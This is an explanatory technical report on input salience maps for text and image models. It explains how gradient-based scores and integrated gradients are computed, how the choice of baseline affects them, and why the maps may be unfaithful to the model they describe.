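# Input salience for text tokens and image pixels: how it is computed, compared and tested

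## What an input salience map is

Input salience is a way of explaining a single output of a trained machine learning model for a given input. A salience method gives each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a pixel in an image, a number meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. A salience map displays these numbers as colours over the input. People use these maps mostly on neural networks, whose computations are long and hard to follow and whose inputs, as Bau points out in *Salience Maps* (2024), are often things like single pixels that mean little on their own. They are also called saliency maps, sensitivity maps, heat-maps and feature attributions, among other names. Maps of where people's eyes rest on a picture share the name but are a different thing.

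PAIR's *Components and Features*, the documentation of a Google tool for inspecting models, uses the film review "this movie was terrible!" as an example. Suppose a classifier labels the review negative. A salience map might colour "terrible" strongly and the other words faintly, and a viewer will conclude that "terrible" contributed most to the label.

For an image, a salience map is supposed to show where in the picture the evidence for the model's answer lay. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which the image classifier VGG-16, which chooses among 1,000 classes, receives a picture of a dog beside a book and returns "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two salience methods mark the dog and some areas around the book, while a third, Grad-CAM, marks only the book. Some of this disagreement comes from errors and noise, and some arises because "how much did this part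 matter?" can mean different things.

### The model as a function

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers, x₁ to x_d, and returns one number, the target score. Someone has to choose the target score because most models output many numbers at once (VGG-16 outputs 1,000, one per class). A map for "greyhound" and a map for "eel" explain different functions, even when the network and the photograph are the same.

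For a classifier the target score is usually a logit or a probability. A logit is the raw score S_c that the network computes for class c. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k)

A word can get different scores in a map of a class's logit and a map of its probability. Suppose the review classifier gives the negative class a logit of 2 and the positive class a logit of 0. The probability of "negative" is then 0.88. If only the positive logit changes, falling to −1, the probability of "negative" rises to 0.95. So a word whose only effect is to lower the positive logit gets a score of zero in a map of the negative logit, and a score above zero in a map of the negative probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, faced the same choice when they generated artificial images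 to represent a class. They maximised the logit because the probability can be increased merely by lowering the logits of the other classes.

A model's input must also be numeric. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. If "this movie was terrible!" makes five tokens and each embedding holds 768 numbers, the model's input is 3,840 numbers. An image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high is therefore 150,528 numbers.

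The gradient is the list of rates at which the target score changes with each of these numbers. If the entry for x₁ is 2, then raising x₁ by 0.01 while holding the other numbers fixed raises the target score by about 0.02. This prediction is accurate only for small steps, because the rate itself changes as the input changes. In an image, a small step might make a pixel slightly redder. A word such as "terrible" can't be changed by one per cent, so for text the gradient describes a small change to the word's embedding, and the resulting vector will generally not be the embedding of any word.

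### Sensitivity and contribution

People tend to read a salience map as showing both sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a part of the input changed slightly, and contribution is how much of the output that part accounts for. The two can differ even in a very simple function. Let f = 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 5, so that f = 5.

| Input | Value | Sensitivity (gradient) | Contribution, measured from zero |
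|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The output is three times as sensitive to a as to b, but the whole output comes from b. A sensitivity map would therefore highlight a, while a contribution map would highlight b, and both would be correct.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same point with an investment example. A person's capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the rates, and the second investment's rate is much higher. But suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and asks where the final $115,000 came from. The first investment then accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000,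 a slip, since the parts have to add up), so the ranking is reversed.

The terms for this distinction vary between papers. Ancona and colleagues call the two quantities local and global attribution, while Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call them sensitivity and saliency. This report uses sensitivity and contribution because they are harder to confuse.

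Both quantities are easy to compute for a linear function. In a neural network, however, the gradient differs from one input to the next, and it can be close to zero at the actual input even when the part matters a great deal, which is called saturation. A contribution always needs a reference point, or baseline. The baseline was zero in the table, but the choice is much less obvious for a sentence or a photograph.

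A model's sensitivity to a feature and that feature's contribution to a prediction differ in practice. In a regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the plain gradient consistently gave three variables with linear effects a score close to one. These scores accurately reflect the model's sensitivity, but they don't show how much each variable added to a particular prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, go further, claiming that in practical networks the two notions almost always yield entirely different sets of features.

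The right quantity depends on what the user wants to know. A user looking for the smallest change to an image that would fool the classifier needs sensitivities, while one asking why the classifier gave a particular output probably wants contributions. Sarpong and Commey distinguish both from a feature's causal effect, which is what would happen to the prediction if someone intervened on the feature from outside. Attribution methods measure causal effects only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and studies seldom state those assumptions.

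### From the model to the coloured map

Nearly all salience methods go through the same steps, though some skip one.

1. The user chooses the target score, for instance the logit of "negative". In the tool that PAIR documents, the user can switch the class to "positive" for the same review and see which words would push the model the other way.
2. The method computes a number or a vector for each part. A gradient supplies one number for every dimension of a token's embedding and one for every colour channel of a pixel. A perturbation method, which removes or masks a part and runs the model again, gets a single number directly: the target score before, minus the target score after.
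3. Where a part has several numbers, the method reduces them to one score. Say "terrible" has the embedding (−2, 1) and the gradient (−0.8, 0.6). The length of the gradient is 1.0. The dot product of gradient and embedding is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. For pixels, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among the three channels.
4. The software normalises the scores, often by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1.
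5. The software turns the scores into colours and lays them over the text or image.

The third step determines what the map measures. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, while the dot product, according to Bastings and Filippova, measures the word's marginal effect on the prediction, which is a contribution.

It also determines whether the scores have a sign. A length is never negative, so it yields unsigned scores, which show only magnitude. The dot product yields signed scores, which are positive for parts that raised the target score and negative for parts that lowered it. In a review reading "terrible plot, wonderful acting", an unsigned map may highlight "terrible" and "wonderful" in the same way. A signed map for the negative class can show them in opposite colours, commonly red for parts that raise the score and blue for parts that lower it. Ancona and colleagues left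 the original image-gradient maps out of their comparison because taking absolute values hides any evidence against the class.

After normalisation, two tokens with scores of 0.002 and 0.001 can look exactly like two tokens with scores of 20 and 10. A bright patch therefore means only that a part scored high relative to the rest of the same map, and that part may have had almost no effect on the output.

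### Faithfulness and plausibility

A salience map can misrepresent the model it is meant to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, because nothing in it would lead the judge to doubt it.

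They also describe an imaginary system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and they would make better decisions with the map than without it, even though the marks would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So neither users' approval nor an improvement in their work is evidence that a map is faithful.

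In the example of the dog and the book, a map that marks only the book is implausible, because the book is not part of what makes the dog a greyhound. Whether the map is also unfaithful is much harder to tell. VGG-16 had very low confidence in its answer, and it may have used something near the book. There is no ground truth to check the map against, as *Saliency Maps* also acknowledges. For the same reason, a map that neatly outlines the dog should not count as more faithful just because it looks right.

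A simple experiment can sometimes show that a salience map is misleading. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a small recurrent network, a type of model that reads a sentence word by word. The gradient scores were concentrated on the second clause, with almost no weight on "I hate the movie". But the network had correctly labelled the sentence very negative, and when the researchers gave it the second clause alone, it confidently labelled that positive. So the network must have relied on the words with low scores. Li and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the gradient, which is only a rough guide to a word's contribution when the function is strongly curved. The example is a single sentence and the model is old and small, but researchers still test maps by changing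 the input and checking whether the output changes as the map implies.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds that check into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask token, and a stated tolerance. One of the definition's two conditions is that the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. Li's map would fail this condition if the intervention were deleting the first clause. The definition fits with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful outright. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different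 assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

Even a faithful map leaves out a lot, including how tokens interact, because it gives each token only one score. In "not bad", the meaning comes from the pair, so any division of it between the two words is somewhat arbitrary. Bastings and Filippova, who favour salience methods, acknowledge that a set of per-token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

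### From image gradients to tools for text and images

The salience map for deep networks dates from 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of an image. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with using the technique earlier, in 2010, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces the idea back to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus instead slid a grey square across the image and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. Li and colleagues applied gradients to text in 2015, using word embeddings in place of pixels. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) applies the technique to film reviews and reads the map as a list of the words that need to change least to change the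 class score most. Many of the methods now in common use, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, appeared in 2016 and 2017. For a while researchers also debated whether a language model's attention weights, which likewise give one number per token, could serve as explanations. Bastings and Filippova argued against this in 2020 because attention describes one point in the computation, where the token representations may already have mixed, while most salience methods cover the whole path from input to output. The same year, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues released LIT, a tool for language models, in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020). It is now called the Learning Interpretability Tool and draws maps over both tokens and pixels.

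## Scores from a single gradient

The simplest salience methods use only the gradient of the target score at the actual input. The image maps of 2013 and the text maps of 2015 were both made this way. LIT offers two versions for text, gradient norm and gradient times input. Gradient norm is the length of each token's gradient, and gradient times input is the dot product of that gradient and the token's embedding. The two methods can rank the words of a sentence in opposite orders.

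### One backward pass

In the forward pass, a neural network computes the target score layer by layer from the input. Backpropagation then goes through the layers in reverse, multiplying the rates of change found so far by each layer's own rates. For example, a toy network might have inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, a hidden value h = 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, and an output f = 3h² = 3. At these values, f changes 6 times as fast as h. Since h changes by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by −1 for each unit of x₂, the gradient is (6 × 2, 6 × −1) = (12, −6).

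Developers mostly use backpropagation in training, to compute how the model's error changes with each weight. Covert and Lee (2022), in the University of Washington lecture *Propagation-based explanations*, describe two changes that turn backpropagation into a salience method. With the weights held fixed, the backward pass starts from the prediction instead of the error and continues past the first layer to the input.

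One backward pass computes the gradient of one target score with respect to the whole input, giving a vector for each token or three numbers for each pixel. Maps for two classes therefore require two passes.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the use of the gradient by comparing the network to a linear model. Close to the actual input x, a small change δ moves the target score by roughly the dot product of gradient and change:

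f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ

The network therefore behaves locally like a linear model with weights g, and in a linear model the size of a weight is a natural measure of importance.

### From a vector to one score

Let g be the gradient for one token, x its embedding, and d the number of entries in each. The common ways of getting a single score are:

- L1 norm: Σₖ |gₖ|
- L2 norm: √(Σₖ gₖ²)
- mean: (1/d) Σₖ gₖ
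- gradient times input: Σₖ gₖxₖ

Suppose token 1 has gradient (3, −4) and embedding (0.1, 0.2), and token 2 has gradient (1, 0) and embedding (2, 1).

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| L2 norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √(1 + 0) = 1 | 1 |
| Mean | (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |

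The top token depends entirely on the reduction. If the software also drops the signs before drawing the map, the mean gives a tie.

Both norms measure how sensitive the target score is to changes in a token's embedding. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every entry of the embedding moves up or down by the same small amount. The two norms usually agree, but a gradient of (5, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (3, 3) and a smaller L1 norm. Some researchers use the mean absolute value, which is the L1 norm divided by d and so gives the same ranking as the L1 norm.

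The plain mean is harder to defend. It is proportional to the change in the target score when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and there's no reason to think this direction is meaningful. Large positive and negative entries also cancel, as they nearly do for token 1. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier paper that used the mean. In its own tests on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, the mean did far worse than either norm.

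A high norm doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the class. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. These results are compatible because the output can be very sensitive to a word that counts against the label.

In a two-class model that turns one logit into a probability p with the sigmoid function, tokens rank the same whether the scores come from the gradient of the logit or of the probability. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, and this factor is the same for every token. At p = 0.99 it makes every score about a hundred times smaller, but normalising the scores removes the difference. With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability also depends on the gradients of the other logits, so the ranking can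 change.

### Gradient times input as an estimate of removal

Gradient times input comes from the same linear approximation. Replacing a token's embedding x with the zero vector is a change of δ = −x, so the target score should fall by about g · x. A positive salience score therefore predicts that the target score would drop without the token, and a negative one that it would rise. PAIR gives users the same interpretation. In the example, zeroing token 2 should lower the target score by about 2. Token 1 has a much steeper gradient, but its embedding is so short that zeroing it barely changes the target score.

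For a linear model the estimate is exact. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a library of explanation methods, uses this case to motivate the score, since each gradient entry is a coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value is what the feature adds to the output. For a deep network the estimate can be inaccurate, because the gradient describes small steps and the step from a real embedding to zero is usually large. A zero vector also differs from a missing word, because the word's position in the sentence remains and the model may never have seen such a vector in training.

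According to *Matryoshka attribution*, researchers who study the internal parts of language models rediscovered the score and use it under the name attribution patching.

For a value inside the model, the score is usually the gradient times the difference in that value between two runs, for example on two versions of a prompt, so the second run replaces zero as the baseline. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes that it equals gradient times input when the path has only one step.

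### Pixels and the value zero

A pixel has three gradient values, one for each color channel. If they are 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.4 for blue, taking the largest absolute value gives the pixel a score of 0.9. This score again measures sensitivity. It drops the sign and the channel, so the map can't show whether more green would raise or lower the class score.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. They used the gradient map to seed a colour-based segmentation, which filled in the rest of the object, and reached an error of 46.4%. The winning system's error was 29.9%, but unlike their network, it was trained on object locations. So large gradients tended to fall on or near the object, though this is weak evidence about which pixels the network relied on.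 Raw gradient maps of images look speckled, and some later methods smooth them by averaging the maps from noisy copies of the input.

For a pixel, gradient times input multiplies each color channel's value by its gradient and adds up the three products. The score estimates the effect of setting the pixel to zero, so if the software stores black as (0, 0, 0), a black pixel scores zero however large its gradient. A classifier might depend heavily on a dog's black nose, and the map would still leave the nose blank.

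What counts as zero depends on how the software encodes colours. Take a model with a single grey pixel and the output f = 2x, where black is 0 and white is 1. Now store the same pixel on a scale from −1 to 1 and adjust the model to match, so that f = x + 1. Every picture produces the same output as before, but the scores differ:

| Pixel | Score on the 0 to 1 scale | Score on the −1 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
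| Black | 0 | −1 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 0 |
| White | 2 | 1 |

Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so in their network the pixels without a score would be those of average colour. If a white handwritten digit on a black background is encoded on the 0 to 1 scale, only the strokes can get a score. The map can then be misleading, because it will trace the digit neatly even if the network relied on the empty space around it.

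### Layers that ignore a vector's length

Gradient times input can also be wrong when no value is zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the input is 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, the quantities are 12 and 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient is 120, so gradient times input gives 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change.

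The opposite error can also occur, where a token determines the output but gets a score of exactly zero. The following derivation is the author's own. Suppose a token's vector x goes directly into a layer whose output doesn't depend on the vector's length, and x reaches the rest of the model only through that layer.

1. Multiplying x by any positive number c leaves the layer's output unchanged, so f(cx) = f(x).
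2. The target score therefore doesn't change with c, and its derivative with respect to c is zero.
3. By the chain rule, that derivative at c = 1 is g · x.
4. So g · x = 0, whatever the later layers do.

Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the layer divides it by its length to give (0.6, 0.8), and the target score is 10 times the first entry, which is 6. The gradient is (1.28, −0.96), and its L2 norm of 1.6 reflects the token's influence on the score. Gradient times input is 3.84 − 3.84 = 0, even though replacing the token with one whose vector is (−3, 4) would change the score from 6 to −6.

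Layer normalisation, a standard part of modern language models, is very nearly such a layer. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector would leave the output unchanged if not for a tiny constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove a close counterpart of the result above. The gradient-times-input scores of the layer's inputs sum to the total score of its outputs multiplied by ε/(ε + variance). The default ε in AllenNLP's *transformer embeddings*, a software module for models like BERT, is 10⁻¹². With a variance of 0.01, the factor is about one ten-billionth.

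The result holds only approximately for BERT's word vectors. As *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes, BERT first adds a vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to, then normalises the sum. Doubling only the word vector changes the direction of that sum, so the output can change. By the same derivation, the score of the whole sum is still practically zero, so the word vector's score is nearly the negative of the two added vectors' combined score. This makes the word vector's score hard to interpret as the word's own contribution. It may also partly explain why Bastings and colleagues found gradient times input much less accurate on BERT than on an older recurrent network.

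Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor in layer normalisation and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass when computing gradient times input. They tested this on film reviews by starting from a blank sentence and restoring the words in order of their scores. A better ranking should raise the correct class's probability sooner, so they measured the area under the curve of that probability. The area rose from 0.847 to 0.855 with the attention change alone, to 0.907 with the normalisation change alone, and to 0.908 with both, so nearly all the gain on this dataset came from the normalisation change.

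Many newer models, including Llama, also carry the token's vector around the normalisation layer by a second path, so the exact zero does not apply to them. Normalisation still distorts their gradients, because when one part of a vector shrinks, the layer scales up the rest. Edin and colleagues tested gradient times input on seven models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 families, using six text datasets. One of their measures was how much the prediction worsens when the top-scored tokens are removed. On the larger Gemma model, gradient times input scored between 0.00 and 0.08 on five of the six datasets, while their own corrected gradient, which includes the normalisation repair, scored between 0.39 and 0.48. The gap was smaller on most other models. The normalisation repair did not help everywhere. On the larger Qwen model, leaving it out raised this measure on five datasets, although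 it made a companion measure worse on most of them.

### Evidence that one gradient misses

Under saturation, both scores come out too low for a part that matters.

Repeated evidence can have a similar effect. Attention gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If two tokens carry the same information and each has a weight of 0.5, attending slightly less to one moves weight to the other and barely changes the output. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient through such an attention score is close to zero even when the two tokens together have a large effect. With the thresholds they chose, they found this pattern in every input they examined. A token's information also passes through attention by another route, so its salience score may not be near zero. Still, a low score for one of two near-synonyms is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

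### Cost

The main attraction of these methods is speed. Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.017 seconds for gradient times input on a film review, against 0.024 seconds for the prediction itself. Covert and Lee point out that the amount of computation depends only weakly on the number of input features. Removing 50 words one at a time, by contrast, takes 50 extra runs of the model. Integrated gradients falls in between, and its running time grows with the number of steps, according to PAIR's LIT tutorial, *Learning Interpretability Tool*.

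Both scores require access to the model's internals, so a developer who can only send the model text and read its reply can't compute either one. For gradient norm, the model has to return its tokens and their gradients to LIT, and for gradient times input it also has to return the embeddings.

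## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Saturation can reduce the gradient to zero even for a part of the input that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. This function rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient norm and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases f from 0 to 1.

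Image classifiers saturate in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the classifier Inception V4 as a photograph brightens from black to its full colours. The score of the correct class climbs while the photograph is still dim, then hardly changes. The gradient at the full-colour photograph therefore reflects almost none of the rise.

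### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, collects gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α is the fraction of the way from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them, and the first factor is the distance that feature i moves. Software approximates the integral with a sum:

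1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient of the target score at each of these inputs.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply each entry by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

As with gradient times input, adding up the products for a token or a pixel gives it one signed score.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path takes x from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total rise in f. The method also gives the correct score in the attention example from the previous section, where gradient times input gave 360 for a true change of 180. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient rises linearly from 0 to 120, so its average is 60 and the score is 3 × 60 = 180.

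### Completeness and the number of steps

The sum is less accurate than the integral. With 10 steps, the points in the example are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at the first four points. The fifth is at the kink, x = 1, where the slope is undefined, and this calculation uses 0 there. The score is therefore 2 × 4/10 = 0.8.

| Steps | Points with gradient 1 | Score | Shortfall |
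|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A user can detect this error without knowing the correct scores, because exact integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Running the model on the input and on the baseline gives that difference, here 1 − 0 = 1. If the scores add up to only 0.8, the approximation needs more steps.

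Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. The number of steps needed also depends on where the points lie. In the example, 10 points at the midpoints of the steps (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on) would give exactly 1. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, used only 8 steps. That may be enough for a given model and input, but the only way to tell is to check the completeness gap.

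A small gap doesn't prove that the individual scores are accurate. If one token's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the total is still right. The check also can't detect a bad baseline, because the exact scores are complete for every baseline. Researchers have proved that complete scores can still mislead.

### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method for its mathematical properties because they didn't trust the available experiments. When an explanation did poorly on a test, they couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong, the model was behaving oddly, or the altered images were unlike anything in the training data. They treated two axioms as fundamental and completeness as a further desirable property.

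The **sensitivity** axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient and gradient times input both fail this test on the example above. Guided backpropagation, an image method that alters the backward pass, also violates the axiom. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

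Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they produce the same output for every input, even if they compute that output differently. Gradients satisfy this, since the chain rule makes the intermediate steps cancel. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't. They pass the output back through the network using finite differences instead of gradients, so their scores can depend on how the network divides the computation between its layers.

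**Completeness** requires the scores to add up to the whole change in output, which rules out results like the 360 above. It implies the first sensitivity axiom, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature's score must equal the entire change.

Many methods satisfy all of these properties, because any path from the baseline to the input gives scores that add up to the change in the function's output. For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path gives each feature 0.5. If x₁ changes first, it gets 0, because its gradient is zero while x₂ is 0, and x₂ then gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values.

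Symmetry doesn't single out integrated gradients either, because an average over many paths can also satisfy it. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. Averaging over the two orders in which the features could change from baseline to input gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

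The axioms do not guarantee that the baseline is neutral, that the model behaves normally along the path, or that removing the top-scored feature would change the output much. Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that their approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method was therefore too strong. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the noise in image maps to the straight path.

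A badly chosen baseline can also bring saturation back. With a baseline of 1.5 in the example, the whole path is flat and x again gets a score of 0. The output is the same at both ends of a flat path, so a total of zero is correct for that comparison, and the remedy is to choose a baseline with a different output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) instead treats flat paths as a failure of integrated gradients.

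### Baselines for text

The scores explain the difference between two outputs, so a baseline should represent the absence of information. No value does this perfectly. Ancona and colleagues note that the baseline has to come from the same space as the inputs, so its value may also occur as a real input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that predicts health risks from blood sugar and other data. A patient with a blood sugar level of zero would be in mortal danger, but with a baseline of zero, that measurement would get a score of zero.

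The original baseline for text was the zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents a word with no importance. They acknowledged that this baseline doesn't correspond to any valid text. For their translation system, they set every embedding to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. Those markers therefore always scored zero, even if they affected the translation.

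A padding token fills the unused positions when a program processes texts of different lengths together. It is a common baseline, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used it for the user's text, falling back to an end-of-text token. But models usually learn to skip padding, so their output may not be meaningful when it appears in the middle of a sentence. Some models also have an unknown token, which replaces words outside the vocabulary. It signals that a word is present without identifying it, but it rarely appears in the input of models that split rare words into pieces.

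The mask token is a better-justified baseline, at least for models like BERT that learn by filling in masked words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends it when a model has one, because the model has been trained to treat it as a missing word. Tests on BERT with known important words show that the choice of baseline matters in practice.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the same case for a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position. Autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time and include most of today's chatbots, have no mask token, and zero vectors and padding are both off-distribution inputs for them.

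The evidence on large language models is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from a zero baseline performs poorly on them. In its example, early tokens got disproportionately high scores, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The gradients were largest near the baseline, where the inputs were least like real text, so those points dominated the sum. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses salience scores to steer models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, on both language models and vision-language models. These findings are compatible, because *GrAInS* compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient and with an average over noisy copies of the input, and the method can outperform both even when points near the baseline dominate its sum.

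### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for photographs. With this baseline, a black pixel scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. Gradient times input has the same problem when black is stored as zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a map of a killer whale that leaves out the black parts of the animal. Dark pixels that are not quite black can get a score, but their small difference from the baseline shrinks it.

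Unlike gradient times input, integrated gradients gives the same scores however the software encodes colours, as long as the baseline is the same picture. In the grey-pixel example from the previous section, a white pixel scores 2 on both scales when the baseline is black.

With a white baseline, white pixels get zero attribution instead of black ones, and any other single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. A popular remedy is to average the maps from a black and a white baseline. For a linear model, this average is identical to the map from a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero attribution. In a deep network, the two maps need not cancel exactly at those pixels.

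Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids the choice of a colour. But blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the map favours edges and fine texture over smooth areas. A baseline of random noise also avoids the choice, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, and those pixels will get little or no score. Averaging the maps from many noise baselines reduces this effect.

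Expected gradients, a variant by Erion and colleagues, draws its baselines from the training data, so a pixel's score reflects how it differs from the pixels of other real photographs. The method converges more slowly because it has to sample both baselines and points along the paths.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested these options on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scored pixels. Baselines made from noise or training images did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, but that result reveals little about the model because the method and the test both used blurring to represent missing pixels. The article does not name a best baseline.

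The effect of changing the baseline also depends on the kind of image. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well maps matched regions that people had marked, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For integrated gradients on Inception, replacing a black baseline with the average of two random ones raised the AUC on ordinary photographs from 0.655 to 0.689. On retina scans, with a different model, the same change lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791. Because people marked the regions, these numbers measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

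Recent work has tailored the baseline to the question being asked. Sarpong and Commey mention using an input from another class, so that the scores explain why the model chose one class over the other. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues for something similar in medicine, where zero can be a meaningful value. Its ideal baseline is a version of the patient's data that gets a neutral prediction and differs only in the features that caused the original prediction. The paper proves that all the score then falls on those features, which follows almost directly from the formula because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 for every unchanged feature. Such a counterfactual is hard to produce, and any error in which features it changes also affects which features can get a score.

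*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) reduces the dependence on a single baseline by sampling baselines along the path. This takes less computation than drawing them from the training data, but it can bring back some of the saturation. In the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), baselines spread evenly between 0 and 2 would give an average score of 0.25 instead of 1, because half of them lie on the flat part.

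### Paths between words

Even with a good baseline, a straight path through embedding space passes through points that don't correspond to any token. In the sentence "the movie was good!", the vector halfway between the embeddings of the padding token and "good" belongs to no word. A mask baseline has the same problem, because ordinary training includes the mask and the word but not mixtures of their embeddings.

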